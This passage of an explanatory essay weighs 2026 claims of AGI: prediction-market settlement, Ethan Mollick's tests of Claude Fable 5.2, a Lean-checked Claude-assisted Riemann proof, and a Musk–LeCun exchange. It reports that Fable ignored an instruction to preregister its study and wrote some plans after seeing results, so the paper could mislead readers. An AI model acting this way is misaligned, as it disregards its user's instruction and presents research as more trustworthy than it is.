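The prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi have let people bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Settling these bets does not require testing a machine, but someone has to decide what counts as an announcement, and Brockman's remarks show how difficult that can be.

If the rules require a statement by the company, his remarks are not enough. He gave a personal opinion, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. If a statement from any senior executive counts, "I do think we're there" looks sufficient, because he is OpenAI's president. "Welcome to the AGI era" is less clear, because an era can begin before people agree on which system started it.

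Traders also have to predict what OpenAI will say. Suppose there is a 70% chance that its leaders will privately believe they have AGI by a certain date, but only a 20% chance that the company would then announce it. If it would never announce AGI without believing in it, the chance of an announcement is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. A reader who saw a market price of 14% might think traders doubted the technology, when they mostly doubted that OpenAI would announce it. Altman's low opinion of the term is a reason to expect a gap between what OpenAI's leaders believe and what the company announces.

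### Jagged AGI

The dispute extended to other models in November. Ethan Mollick, who had counted three of the four Metaculus tasks as complete in February, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He admitted that this leaves out most actual jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world. He called Fable "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that its ability was still very uneven.

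He gave the model several large projects with little guidance:

- *Hardware*: Fable turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console and wrote six games for it. Mollick knew of no public instructions, but it worked on the first try.
- *Business*: he asked for a company that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and designed a service that tells equipment sellers about planned public works.
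- *Teaching*: it rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works.
- *Research*: it chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper.

Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the business plan. But he stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, and the model's own estimate of its chance of success was 20% to 40%. The plan is therefore not evidence that Fable could earn $20,000, let alone meet Huang's earlier definition.

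The failures were mostly of judgement. Fable's first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and when Mollick asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. The research paper estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, a result Mollick found neat. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

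More seriously, Fable did not follow Mollick's instruction to preregister the study, which means committing publicly to a hypothesis and method before looking at the results. Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. Readers who thought the paper was preregistered would have trusted it too much. Mollick wrote that no person had fully checked the results.

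Mollick's verdict seems slightly stricter than his definition. The definition requires expert performance at *most* computer tasks, but he declined to call Fable AGI because it fell well behind people in important parts of *many* tasks. Fable is AGI by his wording if those tasks are fewer than half of the total, but not if an expert must be able to rely on every important part of the work. Mollick is one person judging projects he chose himself, so his account is better evidence of what the gaps look like than of how common they are.

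### A proof nobody fully understands

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked out with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function. For some values of *s*, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. The hypothesis states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is ½. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

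Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He steered the research toward a promising approach, and Claude developed the arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Lean cannot tell whether the author has stated the right theorem, however. As IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explained on the first day, experts also had to check the statement and look for hidden assumptions. Members of the Lean community did this within a day:

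1. They confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled.
2. They used two independent tools to check that the theorem matched the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
3. They confirmed that the proof relied on no extra unproven assumptions.
4. They ran several independent proof checkers on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. For two of the checkers, there are formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

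On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge says he has also proved a more general version.

People mean different things by "solved", even for the Riemann Hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it, but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge would get the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and said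 nobody yet fully understands it.

These disagreements are still much smaller than the one about Astra. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the hypothesis long before anyone proved it, so a computer could check the proof even though no one could read it all. No one could have checked Brockman's claim this way, because there was no agreed statement to check it against.

The proof is strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics. It is also a good candidate for a revolutionary scientific breakthrough, which Chen and colleagues do not require of AGI but others might, though a mathematician directed the work. But it does not raise the score under Hendrycks's definition, which caps the points for mathematics. An internal version of Claude produced the proof, so the AGI Society's warning also applies, and the proof should not count as an achievement of Fable 5.2.

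The proof also upset the order in which researchers had expected AI to reach milestones. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve problems like this one slightly later than they expected machines to do every task better than human workers. By November 2026, AI had done most of the work on such a proof, but Fable 5.2 could not tell that a course website was boring. A forecaster who had waited for a Millennium Prize problem as the last sign of AGI would have been misled by assuming that the tasks hardest for people are also hardest for machines.

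### Superintelligence and driving lessons

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk made a stronger claim than Brockman or Huang had. Replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived" and welcomed readers to the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people and accelerates technological change. El Cronista reports that he did not say which model he meant. The proof was presumably his main evidence, since he had called it a feat of superintelligence the day before.

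Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had just learned that superintelligence existed, but there were still no level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive themselves in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

Musk's inference is weak because a superhuman feat in one field doesn't make a system superhuman in general. Superintelligence in the usual sense would also include driving, teaching and negotiating, none of which the Riemann proof involved.

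LeCun's reply combines two standards of very different difficulty, level 5 driving and the skill of a 17-year-old after 20 hours of lessons. Level 5 requires a car to cope with every road and all weather, which few of those new drivers could do, so a machine could match them and still be far from level 5. Comparing learning times is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but Chollet also takes earlier experience into account, and a 17-year-old has already spent years watching traffic, judging distances and learning how people behave.

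Driving falls within AGI even though it is physical, because the car supplies the power and movement, and a learner mostly has to acquire perception and judgement. A fairer test would take a general model that has never controlled a car, give it 20 hours of practice, and then have it take the ordinary driving exam. This would measure how quickly the model learns an everyday skill, which can't be inferred from a proof in number theory or from the absence of level 5 cars.
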